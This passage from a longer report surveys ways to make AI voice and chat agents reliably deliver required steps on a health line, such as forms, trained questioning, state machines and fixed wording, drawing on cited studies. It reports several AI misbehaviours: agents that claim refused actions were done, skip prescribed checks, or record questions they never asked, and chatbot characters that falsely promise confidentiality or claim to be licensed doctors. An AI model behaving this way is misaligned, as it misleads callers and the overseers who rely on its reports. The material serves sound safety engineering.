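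Karov and colleagues ran 87 test scenarios five times each with GPT-4o. The model succeeded in 90.2% of runs with the forms, 86.1% with chain of thought, in which it reasons freely before it answers, and 81.5% with direct answers. The tests it passed only with the forms mostly required it to avoid offering services that didn't exist or to decide whether to apply an instruction again. That decision matters for obligations that can come due twice, such as a referral after a second mention of self-harm.

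The lead over chain of thought amounts to fewer than four of the 87 scenarios. Running each scenario five times reduces the noise from the model's randomness but doesn't add new situations. With so few scenarios, the 90.2% has a margin of error of about six points, although comparing the methods scenario by scenario could be more precise. The company behind Parlant also designed the forms, wrote the tests and ran them inside its own product. The worked examples in the prompt included completed forms for the version that used forms, but only final responses for the chain-of-thought version. Some of the advantage may come from those better examples.

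Filling in the forms also delays the reply. The module that writes the reply produced an average of 596 tokens with a form, 330 with chain of thought and 54 with neither, and a caller has to wait in silence while the model generates the extra text. A completed form doesn't prove that the model followed its instructions, since the model can restate a rule correctly and then break it, or record that it asked a question when it didn't. But short answers in fixed fields are easier for a person or a program to check against the transcript than free-form reasoning.

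### Turning a checklist into a reward

Prompts and forms leave the model unchanged, but training can make it more inclined to ask before it answers. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) shows this with a benchmark called AskBench. A language model removes or blurs important details in exam questions with known answers, and the removed details become a list of checkpoints. In one example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes a question about "a patient" with chest pain. The model being tested has to find out the patient's age, medical history, how suddenly the pain began and what the ECG shows.

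During training, a judge plays the user and reveals only what the model asks about. It also marks which checkpoints each question addresses, and the training program converts its decisions into rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers when it should still be gathering information | −2.0 |
| Asks something that addresses no checkpoint | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the checkpoints | +0.8 |
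| Asks about all of them in one turn | +1.0 |
| Gives the correct answer on the last turn | +1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

The model attempts the same conversation several times, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. For the health line, the same heavy penalty would apply to early advice instead of the early answer.

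Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 400 conversations with missing details. Among conversations in which the model gave an answer, the share with every checkpoint resolved rose from 21.4% before training to 67.9% after. The share of correct answers rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. Prompting the model to ask supplementary questions before answering gave 50.3% and 49.1%, respectively. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, resolved every checkpoint only 12.4% of the time but still answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, presumably because it guessed well. A test of a health agent that scored only the quality of its advice would miss this kind of omission.

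The trained model also asked more questions than it needed to. On a separate set of clearly specified tasks, it answered directly 62.5% of the time, while the original model always did. A version trained to correct users' false claims asked at least one unnecessary question in 46.3% of the conversations designed to test that skill. The reward is also poorly suited to telephone use, because it is highest for a turn that covers every checkpoint at once, and few callers can keep five questions in mind. It also weights all checkpoints equally, so an operator would have to give chest pain extra weight.

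Even after training, the model left something unresolved in about a third of the conversations it answered. The main tests used simulated users and allowed three turns, and the model that scored them had also supplied the training rewards. The checkpoints cover only facts the model must obtain. A similar reward could cover statements it must make, such as the AI disclosure, but AskBench doesn't test this. Developers can also fine-tune a model on generated procedures or derive rewards from temporal-logic checks.

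### Many instructions and long conversations

Newer models have improved most at handling large numbers of simple instructions. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a spring 2026 repeat of a test that asks for a business report containing every word on a list. Models from a year earlier began to lose track when the list reached 200 to 300 words. The limit for newer models was typically closer to 2,000, and GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI agents, notes that including words is only a proxy for following instructions in general. The words have no triggers or deadlines, and the model sees the whole list just before it writes. Still, the result suggests that the number of items is no longer much of a reason to keep a prompt short.

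More demanding rules are still difficult to combine. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten user turns, in which the final reply had to satisfy up to three formatting rules. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every rule in 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. A strong model had solved each task within eight attempts, so all of them were feasible. For most models, the pass rate with three rules was only about a third of the rate with one. Letting the Qwen3.5 27B model reason first raised its score from 22.3% to 37.6%. Rules such as using a keyword an exact number of times are fussier than "say that you are an AI", so these rates probably understate how often an agent would meet the health line's obligations.

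Conversation length made no detectable difference in that test, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. So in a short call, forgetting may be a smaller problem than doing several things at once. But Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark with 50-turn conversations in which accuracy falls as the conversation grows, and the career agent's replies became less compliant after the fifteenth turn.

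In other tests, scores drop as soon as the user asks a second question. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, and most models' scores fell furthest at the first follow-up. However, the judge couldn't see the tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down some correct replies. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, though follow-up questions may also be harder. Both benchmarks measure the quality of answers, which can fall even when the agent includes every required item.

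Callers often reveal the relevant facts a few at a time, and newer models still lose accuracy when this happens. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, researcher Philippe Laban's team tested models on tasks whose details arrived over several messages. Newer models lost 33% compared with receiving everything in one message, while older models lost 39%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

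Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trace much of this loss to models that commit to an answer too early. They first train a model to wait or ask while details are missing. They then give it the details over several turns and train it to match the answer the original model gives when it sees them all in one message. On school mathematics problems, this training recovered 75% to 100% of the lost accuracy in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Four methods that left the models unchanged, including an instruction to wait for all the information, helped little or made things worse. The simulated users were cooperative, and the study didn't train any of the largest models, so a health operator couldn't assume the same gain.

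The closest test to the health line's task comes from the telephone company Dialpad. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios from the procedures that human agents followed in recorded calls. They gave each of 17 models a written procedure and a set of tools, with no extra training. In 90.6% of its conversations, GPT-5.4 called the required tools and met the other conditions that a program could check. Five judge models also assessed whether it had followed the procedure, respected its limits and claimed only actions it had taken, and on average they passed 45.0% of the conversations. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.68 for respecting its limits but 3.51 for following the procedure. Newer models may do better, but an operator who relied only on the program's checks would have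 seen a pass rate about twice as high as the judges' average.

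## Letting a state machine hold the required steps

An agent that works from a written procedure has to reread the conversation on every turn and infer which steps it has finished. In a hybrid design, ordinary code stores the current step and a list of permitted moves, while the language model interprets what the caller says and writes the replies. The code is a state machine, meaning it is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state only by a permitted move. Most moves have a guard, a condition that must be true before the move can happen.

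An agent's success can depend heavily on whether it or a separate system keeps track of the procedure. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned customer-service policies into workflow graphs and tested GPT-5.4 on 40 telecom tasks, counting a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The agent passed 25.0% of the tasks without the graph and 32.5% with the graph in its prompt. It passed 67.5% when a second model judged which steps were complete, code stored the position in the graph, and the agent received the next step as an instruction. On 40 retail tasks, putting the graph in the agent's prompt lowered the pass rate from 57.5% to 35.0%, while tracking progress outside the agent raised it to 72.5%.

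Ilagan and Ilagan (2026), in *A Constraint-Driven Conversational Architecture for Staged Task Interaction Using Large Language Models*, describe the division of labor as a loop that runs on every turn. On the health line, it would go like this:

1. The model classifies the caller's message and extracts any facts in it.
2. Code checks those facts against the rules of the task.
3. Code works out what the current state allows the agent to do and to disclose.
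4. The model writes a reply from that material.
5. Code checks the reply and substitutes a fallback if the reply goes beyond what the state allows.
6. Code updates the state.

Only the controller can make a move, though the model can suggest one. Ilagan and Ilagan also withhold material that belongs to later stages so that the model can't reveal it early. This works well for a caller's medical record but does less to prevent early advice, because a language model has learned a lot of medicine in training and can recommend ibuprofen without being shown a document. The check in step 5 therefore has to recognize advice, which usually takes another model. Their paper presents the design but doesn't measure how well it works.

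### A machine for the health line

The five obligations fit into a machine with seven ordinary states:

| State | The agent's job | Guard for leaving | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say that it is an AI | The audio log shows that the sentence played in full | Red flags |
| Red flags | Ask about each danger sign | A form holds a "no" for every sign | Identity, or Advice if the question doesn't need the record |
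| Identity | Ask for a name and date of birth | The lookup tool returns one match | Record |
| Record | Read the record | The tool returns the record | Advice |
| Advice | Answer the caller's question | The model reports that it has answered | Further help |
| Further help | Say when to seek further help | The audio log shows that the advice played in full | Goodbye |
| Goodbye | End the call | None | Normal end |

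The conversation can move to two more states, Emergency and Nurse, from any state in the table. If the caller raises a new symptom at any point, the conversation returns to Red flags. In a state such as Disclosure, the operator can also restrict the agent to approved sentences, as the strict mode in Parlant's *Message Generation* does.

Suppose a caller hears the disclosure and says that she has had a cough for a week, isn't short of breath, and wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The program is now in the Red flags state. The model extracts the symptom, the question and a "no" for trouble breathing. Code marks that "no" as volunteered, and the program stays in Red flags because the form's chest pain field is still blank. The agent asks about chest pain, but the caller instead asks whether the clinic's pharmacy opens on Saturdays. The agent answers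 this digression (a departure from the current step) in one sentence, then asks about chest pain again because the state hasn't changed.

The caller then says that she'll just take the ibuprofen, thanks the agent and says goodbye. The model responds by proposing the tool call that hangs up. The code blocks the call and returns the missing items to the model. The agent asks her to stay on the line, asks again about chest pain and checks that her breathing is fine. She says she has no chest pain and confirms that her breathing is fine, which completes the form. The program moves to Identity, the lookup tool finds her record, and the agent can advise her about the tablets she actually takes. It tells her when to seek further help and only then ends the call. An agent with only a prompt might have done all this too, but it could also have hung up when she said goodbye.

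### Who decides that a step is finished

Code can check some of the guards in the table, such as whether a sentence played or a lookup matched. Others need a model, such as whether "not really, just a bit tight" means no chest pain. Many products advertised as offering deterministic control leave more of these decisions to the model than "deterministic" suggests.

Salesforce's *Architect Deterministic Conversational Flows with Agent Script* describes a sales agent that had to ask every potential customer about budget, authority, need and timeline. In the first version, the model occasionally skipped a required question when it could guess the answer from an earlier reply. It also lost track of the current step when people changed the subject. The team rebuilt the agent in Agent Script, a language that combines instructions for the model with explicit rules. A variable called "current_step"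 now stores the current step. At the start of each turn, code reads the variable and hands the conversation to a subagent (a smaller agent with one job) for that step.

Code therefore fixes the order of the steps, but the model still decides when each one is over. The subagent's instructions tell the model to call an action that advances the variable when its assessment is complete, and the published example puts no other condition on that action. Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* recommends letting the subagent decide when an answer is satisfactory. A model that used to guess the budget could still enter the budget step, guess, and advance. This is probably less likely when the model has only one job, and the log would show how long the step lasted. Salesforce doesn't report how often the agent skipped questions before or after the change.

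*The Art of Tool Interface Design* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Thinker, a framework that leaves somewhat more of the work to code. Thinker gives the model state machines as tools, a method called state-machine augmented generation. When the model first asks to change a customer's order, the state machine only checks the details and returns a confirmation message for the agent to give. It changes the order after the model reports that the customer has agreed. Thinker can also hide every tool except authentication until the customer's identity is confirmed. The identity check uses a database lookup, but Thinker still relies on the model to judge whether the customer has agreed to a change.

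A guard that needs a model can at least require answers that code can check. On the health line, the model could have to mark each danger sign "yes", "no" or "unclear" and copy out the caller's words. Code would confirm that those words appear in the caller's part of the transcript. The model could still misread them, but it couldn't record an answer that the caller never gave. Code can also enforce simple minimums. The therapy chatbot in *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) stays in its state for exploring emotions until the user has sent at least two messages and a judge model finds that the user has said enough.

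*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured what happens when the stored state is wrong. An agent managed simulated projects over 44 turns, while a user requested steps out of order, canceled one and asked again about finished ones. A program refused any action that the state didn't allow. Wrongly marking a single step as done was enough to ruin a project, wherever the error occurred. When the researchers planted an average of about 0.8 errors per project, the success rate fell from 98% to 72%.

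Ordinary variation in wording can introduce the same errors. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests, the model that matched requests to steps was still right about 97.6% of the time. Over 44 turns that is about one mistake per project, and success with the refusing program fell from 100% to 78%. Agents that read the transcript or a checklist did no worse with the reworded requests, but they had been far less successful with the original ones. A team that tests its guards only with neatly phrased answers will therefore overestimate how reliable they are.

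The program also has to tell the model about a refusal before the model replies. With one of the smaller models, 70 of 86 refused actions came with replies that read as though the agent had carried them out. When the program reported the refusal within the same turn, none of 89 did. On the health line, an agent with this problem might tell a caller "I've checked your record" after the code had refused to open it.

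### Digressions and early answers

For a digression that takes one reply, such as the question about Saturday opening, the program only has to keep the state unchanged. Salesforce's sales agent does this and returns to the open question with a bridging phrase. For a digression with steps of its own, the program needs a stack of paused tasks, so that it can resume the most recently paused one first. Thinker can pause a change to an order's items while the customer changes the delivery address, because the address change has to happen first.

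A stack preserves the caller's place but doesn't prevent delays. If a caller interrupts the chest-pain question to update a phone number, the agent could spend several minutes on the number before asking again. The health line should probably not allow multi-step detours from the Red flags state. The agent can note the request and return to it after giving the advice. In later states a stack is harmless, provided that code rechecks the guards on return, since the caller may have mentioned something new during the detour.

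Designers disagree about what an agent should do when a customer answers a question before it is asked. Salesforce suggests testing an agent by volunteering information that belongs to a later step, and the agent passes if it stays on the current step. Parlant's developer guide *Journeys* describes flows in which the agent may skip several states when a customer supplies several facts at once. Keeping the agent on the current step can make customers repeat themselves. But if the agent may skip states, a model decides whether the customer has really given an answer, and the agent can again miss questions, the problem that led Salesforce's team to rebuild its agent.

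Whether something a caller volunteers should satisfy a requirement depends on the requirement. The agent must always make the AI disclosure itself, because nothing a caller says can replace it. If a caller volunteers that they have a danger sign, that should count immediately, because waiting is risky. If they volunteer that they don't have one, that should count only provisionally, until the agent gets a short confirmation like the one in the call above. People say "I'm fine otherwise" without having considered their breathing, and a direct question makes them consider it.

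Callers also change their answers. Parlant's *Journeys* describes a program that keeps a list of the steps it has visited. If a customer says "Actually, my pickup is somewhere else", the program returns to the pickup address step and removes the later steps from the list. When a caller to the health line takes back a "no", code should erase it from the form and return to Red flags.

### Emergencies and exits to a human

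A caller can mention self-harm while spelling a surname, so every state needs a transition to Emergency, and the program has to check each message for an emergency before doing anything else with it. How well this works depends on the detector. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a state machine that directs patients to specialists on a national telehealth platform. Its emergency detector found only 49% of the emergencies in an expert-labeled test set. The operators had chosen a cautious alarm threshold because every alert goes to an on-call physician. They estimate that about 7% of dialogues are genuinely critical, so in 1,000 dialogues the detector would catch about 34 emergencies and miss 36.

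The platform also shows every user a questionnaire about red flags, to catch any that the detector missed. The health line's Red flags state serves the same purpose, which is a strong reason not to replace it with a clever detector. The health line can also respond to weak signals without alerting a doctor. If a caller says "this headache is killing me", the program can have the agent ask directly about danger signs or thoughts of self-harm, and refer the caller only if the answer clearly indicates a risk.

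An uncertain detector should be able to add a question but not block a step. Zhang and colleagues found this in a second test, where the agent had to detect cues in free text that made a task due. A small model scored 63% with the plain transcript. It scored 55% when it judged what was due in a separate call and a gate enforced that judgment. The gate blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

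Parlant lets developers attach guidelines to a flow as a less strict kind of interrupt. For example, a guideline can have the agent tell patients to call the office immediately if they say their visit is urgent. Guidelines tend to take precedence over the flow's current state. That tendency may be enough for an appointment service, but an emergency referral needs code to make the transition.

The machine also needs a way for callers to leave a state they can't complete. Salesforce's pattern tells the subagent to keep asking follow-up questions until the answer is satisfactory. Without a limit, a caller who doesn't know whether their chest hurts could stay in Red flags forever. Code can count the attempts at each question and move to Nurse after the second unclear answer, passing on the list of open obligations so that the nurse knows what nobody has asked. The same exit helps when the machine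 is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment with the refusing program, the agent omitted 68 steps. In about half of these cases (35), the machine had wrongly marked a permitted step as blocked, and the agent had no way to appeal. If no nurse is free, the agent should give the emergency number, say when to seek help and log the call as incomplete.

### Testing the graph before the first call

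An engineer can check some properties of a state machine before it handles any calls, such as whether every completed path includes a given item. To check this, the engineer deletes the state that delivers the item and searches for a route from the start to the normal end. If no route remains, every call that reaches the normal end must have passed through that state. When two states can deliver the same item, the engineer deletes both.

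Deleting Red flags from the health line's table leaves no route from Disclosure to Advice, so no call can end normally without entering Red flags. Deleting Identity still leaves a route from Red flags directly to Advice and then Goodbye, which is fine because the agent only has to confirm identity before it reads the record. To check that requirement, the engineer searches again with Record as the destination and finds no way to reach it without Identity. For the emergency referral, a short program checks that every state has a move to Emergency.

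The test is most useful when someone edits the machine. Suppose a developer adds a move from Disclosure to Advice for callers who only want the clinic's opening hours. When the test deletes Red flags, the search now finds a route to the normal end, so the test fails. The developer can fix this by creating a separate state for opening hours that allows no medical advice and has its own ending. The search takes a fraction of a second even for a large graph, so a team can run it after every change. Shaposhnikov and colleagues store their machine as a graph partly to allow this kind of analysis, including searches for unreachable states and conflicting conditions.

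The result applies to the running system only if the graph includes every move the system can make. A Parlant flow can jump several states, so an engineer would have to add those jumps to the graph before running the search. PolicyGuide blocks only the first unauthorized change to a customer's account after each user message. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that immediately repeats the blocked action can make the change.

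Even when the graph is accurate, the test shows only that the program entered a state and that its guard reported success. Suppose the line asks five red-flag questions and the guard wrongly accepts 1% of the answers to each. If the errors are independent, about 5% of calls will contain at least one question that was marked as answered but that the caller didn't really answer, and all of these calls will pass the graph test. Each model-based guard is therefore worth measuring separately, on recorded answers that people have labeled, including plenty of vague ones.

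The test also doesn't cover calls that never reach the normal end, and there may be many of them. In a two-month deployment of CLARITY, only 54.7% of 55,856 dialogues reached a diagnostic hypothesis and a referral to a doctor. The system flagged 7.4% of cases as urgent, so emergencies account for only a small part of the rest. Most of the other users presumably left early, and the order of the states determined what they had heard by then. This is why the health line asks about danger signs before it asks for a date of birth.

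### How much the machine improves coverage

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of using the same information about a ten-step project. With only the transcript, and without reasoning before each turn, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of the projects without error. An accurate checklist in the prompt raised this to 55%, and an explicit instruction on each turn, such as "already done", raised it to 84%. A program that also blocked forbidden actions raised it to 98%. The instructions improved the completion rate more than the blocking did, which matters for things the agent must say, because code can't easily block a sentence.

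Stronger models need less of this help. When the same model reasoned before each turn, it completed 80% of the projects from the transcript alone and 95% with refusals, so a state machine does not add 60 points to every agent's performance. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also with reasoning, completed all 32 of its projects from the transcript once the prompt said that each step should happen only once, though with so few projects its true failure rate could be as high as about 9%.

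The benefit may be easy to miss in a quick trial. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, put agents through 703 simulated support conversations and gave a score of zero to any conversation with a missing, extra or misordered tool call. One version of the agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, code showed the model one step at a time and chose the next step from the tool results. GPT-4o scored 0.564 with the single prompt and 0.717 with the state machine, but the difference depended heavily on the situation:

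| Situation | Single prompt | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplies everything and the tools work | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The user can't supply a required detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

A team that tested both designs with cooperative callers would see no reason to build the state machine. GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model, scored 0.649 with the state machine, which is higher than GPT-4o scored without it. These are old models, and the result in the last row is still poor for an agent that will talk to people who are ill and don't know their own medical history.

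Garcia, Cocola and Aceta (2026), in *Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment*, tested small models that can run locally. Their agent helps a factory worker teach a robot by demonstration, and has to keep the steps of each demonstration in order. In the state-machine version, one model call identifies what the worker wants to do, code checks whether the current state allows it, and a second call writes the reply. Averaged over five scenarios, the state machine improved the choice of action in all eight model settings, by 0.01 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from about 0.63 to 0.93.

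In some scenarios the state machine lowered accuracy. When the worker made mistakes or gave commands in the wrong order, the accuracy of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 0.857 to 0.643. When the worker was unsure what to do, the accuracy of Qwen3 14B with reasoning fell from 0.938 to 0.812. Garcia and colleagues attribute some of these drops to reasoning models behaving less predictably. A state machine also helps little if the first call misidentifies the request, because the code then checks the wrong action. Each scenario was small and a single reviewer scored the results, so the individual drops could partly be noise.

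*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) explicitly trades autonomy for predictability. The study tested four open-weight models on 13 business procedures, in 15,475 trials. The procedures consist of tool calls and involve no conversation. In one condition, the model had the full procedure in its prompt. In the other, a server released one step at a time and moved on when the model reported that it had finished. Depending on the model, 76% to 95% of trials followed the procedure when the prompt contained all the steps, and 95% to 99% did when the server released them.

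However, a trial counted as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the expected tools, a standard that would be useless for the health line. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, the share fell under step-by-step delivery for two of the models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They caution that the benchmark doesn't specify which tools each task really needs, so the stricter figures are unreliable too.

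The study's more convincing result concerns correct answers that models reached after skipping the prescribed checks. In a procedure for checking business customers, these made up between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers. Step-by-step delivery reduced this to between 0% and 8%, but it lowered the overall accuracy of the three larger models by 2.5 to 4.7 points. Accuracy fell most on procedures with many branches, probably because a model that sees only one step can't prepare for the next. The study doesn't separate the effects of hiding later steps and controlling the moves between steps. A health line could try keeping an outline of the whole call in the prompt while code still controls the moves.

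Thinker's published gains are large but harder to attribute to the state machine. On simulated retail conversations, Thinker raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.3% to 82.6% and Llama 3.1 405B's from 49.6% to 81.9%. However, the framework also gives the model better search tools and removes clutter from its context, and Wu and colleagues' main comparison tests all of these changes together.

### Whether structure makes a conversation stiff

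A hybrid lets the caller say anything at any point, unlike a telephone menu. Balaji and colleagues describe older systems as rigid and frustrating, and people who have struggled with telephone menus may expect the same from any state machine. Callers using a hybrid may still notice that the agent keeps returning to its question.

Elahimanesh and colleagues ran a randomized trial of how people perceive such an agent. For eight days, 66 Farsi speakers each used one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o. The first guided users through a self-help therapy with a 12-state machine. The second combined the same prompts and knowledge of the therapy in one long prompt. The third was a plain chatbot without the therapy. On a five-point scale, users rated the naturalness of the state-machine version at 3.96, compared with 3.04 for the single prompt and 3.21 for the plain chatbot. The difference is unlikely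 to be due to chance (p = 0.0018), even allowing for the survey's other questions. None of the other ratings, including trust, empathy and satisfaction, differed significantly.

Shorter, more frequent messages may explain the difference. In the conversation logs, the state-machine agent sent each user about 21 messages averaging 230 characters, the single-prompt agent about 15 averaging 409, and the plain chatbot about 10 averaging 635. An agent with one small job per state has less to say at a time, and requiring users to send at least two messages in certain states adds turns. Short turns would suit a telephone line even better than a text chat. The single-prompt agent might have caught up if its prompt had asked for shorter messages, but the trial didn't test this.

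The state-machine version also had two features that the single-prompt version lacked, a long-term memory and a system that chose exercises to fit the user's mood. Elahimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't separate the effect of the machine from that of the memory. The result is good evidence that a structured agent can feel natural, but much weaker evidence that the structure makes it feel that way. The trial also measured only users' perceptions. It didn't report how often each version delivered the required parts of the therapy, so it can't show that the more natural agent delivered more of them.

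Sick people are often in a hurry, so they might be less receptive to a health line than volunteers were to a chatbot that gave them a week of therapy exercises. CLARITY's first pilot is somewhat reassuring, since 80% of the users who gave feedback called the interaction friendly and 31% said that it had asked too few questions.

Delay is a more certain drawback. In Garcia and colleagues' tests, the extra model call and checks added 2.5 to 6.3 seconds per turn in six of the eight settings, and about 40 seconds in the other two. Their hardware was modest, and a commercial service would be faster. Still, a caller who hears several seconds of silence after every answer may well hang up before the agent meets its remaining obligations. On the health line, code can skip the extra model call for fixed sentences such as the disclosure, and play a short acknowledgment while the model generates the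 reply.

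## Delivering approved wording

A state machine can bring a call to the emergency referral, but in most states the model still writes what the caller hears. That hardly matters when the agent asks for a name, but it matters a lot when the agent gives an emergency number, where one wrong digit makes the referral useless, or a disclosure whose wording a regulator has prescribed. A model can also make a message less urgent while keeping its facts, for example by turning "call an ambulance now" into "you may want to consider calling an ambulance."

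An operator can reduce this risk by limiting the model's control over the wording. The strictest option is to have the app display the text, or the telephone system play it, without involving the model. A program can also insert a fixed sentence into the agent's turn, or let the model choose from a list of approved sentences. The loosest option is to let the model word the item itself and have a program check the result before the caller hears it.

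### Text outside the model's reply

Consumer chatbots show crisis messages and break reminders this way. On Claude.ai, a classifier (a small model that scans the conversation) looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction. When it finds them, Anthropic displays a banner with helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the banner comes from a separate detection system, "not from Claude directly". If a user dismisses the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a panel in Google's Gemini that lets users call, text or chat with a crisis line in one touch. Once the panel has appeared, the option to contact the crisis line remains visible for the rest of the conversation.

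Other messages appear after a user has been chatting for some time. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up for long sessions with the text "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* lists these reminders among the features for all users. Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, shows users a reminder after an hour, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*.

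The model can't omit or reword any of these messages. A timed reminder needs only a clock, so its delivery is nearly guaranteed by design. A crisis banner is only as reliable as its detector, and neither Anthropic nor Google gives a miss rate in these announcements. The operator also has to check that the message satisfies the obligation. OpenAI's pop-up suggests a break but doesn't mention AI, so it couldn't serve as the three-hour notice that New York requires from companion chatbots. With a two-hour pause between banners, a user who mentions suicide again after twenty minutes would see another referral only if the model's reply included one.

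A conversation can also contradict a correct message displayed beside it. Character.AI told Levy (2026), in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*, that it uses disclaimers to tell users to treat everything its characters say as fiction and not to rely on them for professional advice. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, tested five of the site's therapist and psychiatrist characters. A line at the bottom of the screen warned that everything said was fiction. But when the tester asked whether the character would share the conversation, all five promised confidentiality, even though the company's terms allow it to distribute and commercialize what users write.

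The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that a Character.AI character called Emilie told an investigator she was a doctor licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five other sites also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania license numbers.

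A small line of fixed text is unlikely to outweigh a direct answer from the character the user is talking to. An operator can reduce the conflict by having a program, instead of the model, give the approved answer when a user asks certain questions, such as "are you a real person?", "is this private?" or "are you a doctor?" Hengesbach and Winters were concerned that their questions about privacy had triggered no such response.

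If the health line plays its AI disclosure as a recording, the program should also add it to the message history. Otherwise, the model has no record of it and might introduce itself a moment later as "Anna from the clinic".

### A fixed sentence in the agent's turn

A program can also have the agent speak a fixed sentence in its usual voice, between passages that the model writes. *Agent speech*, a page in the documentation for LiveKit's voice-agent platform, describes a command that speaks text or plays audio supplied by the developer. The developer can choose whether the caller may interrupt and whether the sentence enters the conversation history. The sentence may have slots for details such as the name of the caller's clinic, which code fills from the operator's records.

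This guarantees that the speech engine receives the approved words, provided that code runs the command at the right time, but the caller may not hear them all. Voice systems produce audio faster than they play it, so when a caller interrupts, the system may have already generated text and audio that it hasn't played. The caller might hear only "If the pain gets worse, call" while the transcript contains the whole referral, including the phone number.

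When a user interrupts, voice platforms can correct the record of what the agent said. OpenAI provides a command that cuts the unplayed audio and deletes the transcript, so that the model's context contains no text the user hasn't heard. LiveKit shortens the transcript to match the speech. Its estimate can be off by a word or two, especially in languages other than English, according to a thread on the company's forum, *Chat context contains text that wasn't spoken due to interruption*. The thread began when a user found text in the history that the agent had never spoken. Such a small error is harmless in most sentences, but it matters when the sentence ends with a telephone number. Deepgram's *Interruption Handling* describes a speech engine that returns the exact text spoken before the interruption. Code can compare that text with the approved sentence and keep the obligation open if an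 essential part is missing.

The program can also turn interruptions off for a single message and back on afterwards, as a LiveKit example does. This suits a short disclosure, but during a long one the agent might keep talking while a caller tries to say that her husband has stopped breathing. Fixed sentences should therefore be short. The operator should test whether the system keeps what the caller says during them, and what the log contains when a caller hangs up halfway through, since the software may record nothing even though the caller heard several words.

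A caller may miss a sentence even if it played in full, for example because they put the phone down to look at a rash. An operator can accept this for most items. But the health line records the emergency referral as delivered only if it played in full and the caller agreed to call or accepted a transfer.

What the model says after the fixed sentence can also undermine it. If code inserts "Call an ambulance now" and the model continues with "although it's probably just a strained muscle", the caller has a reason to ignore the approved words. The simplest protection is for code to end the agent's turn after the fixed sentence and wait for the caller to reply. The model could still play down the danger in its next turn, so the Emergency state also needs approved replies to common objections.

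### Choosing from a catalogue

Code can insert an approved sentence only if it can determine which one is due. That often depends on what the caller has just said, which a model can interpret better than code can. A catalogue of approved sentences lets the model choose which one to deliver without writing the wording itself.

*DuIVRS-2* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Baidu Maps uses this method in a system that telephones businesses to check details such as their names and opening hours. A state machine supplies the replies that are valid at each point in the call. A model with fewer than 2 billion parameters reads the conversation and the options, writes brief reasoning and selects a reply. In a two-month trial with about 3,000 calls a day, the system obtained the requested information 83.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for human callers and 79.9% for the system it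 replaced.

Listing the options in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will choose one of them. In a sample of interactions, a version that chose without reasoning first produced something off the list 2.08% of the time, compared with 0% for a version that reasoned first. A version that wrote its questions freely invented details or lost track of the conversation 1.30% of the time, although annotators defined failure differently for that version. The live system still checks every output. If the model writes something off the list, the program repeats its last valid reply, up to three times, and then returns to the original question. This fallback may be tolerable when asking a shop about its opening hours, but a health line should ask a safety question or transfer the caller instead.

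A catalogue can also eliminate invented sentences and still leave many badly chosen ones, because staying on the list is much easier than choosing correctly from it. On a test set with the normal mix of replies from business owners, human annotators judged only 81.6% of the system's outputs correct. They assessed its reasoning as well as the question it chose, so the share of wrong choices may be smaller than 18.4%.

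### One document for a debt-collection agent

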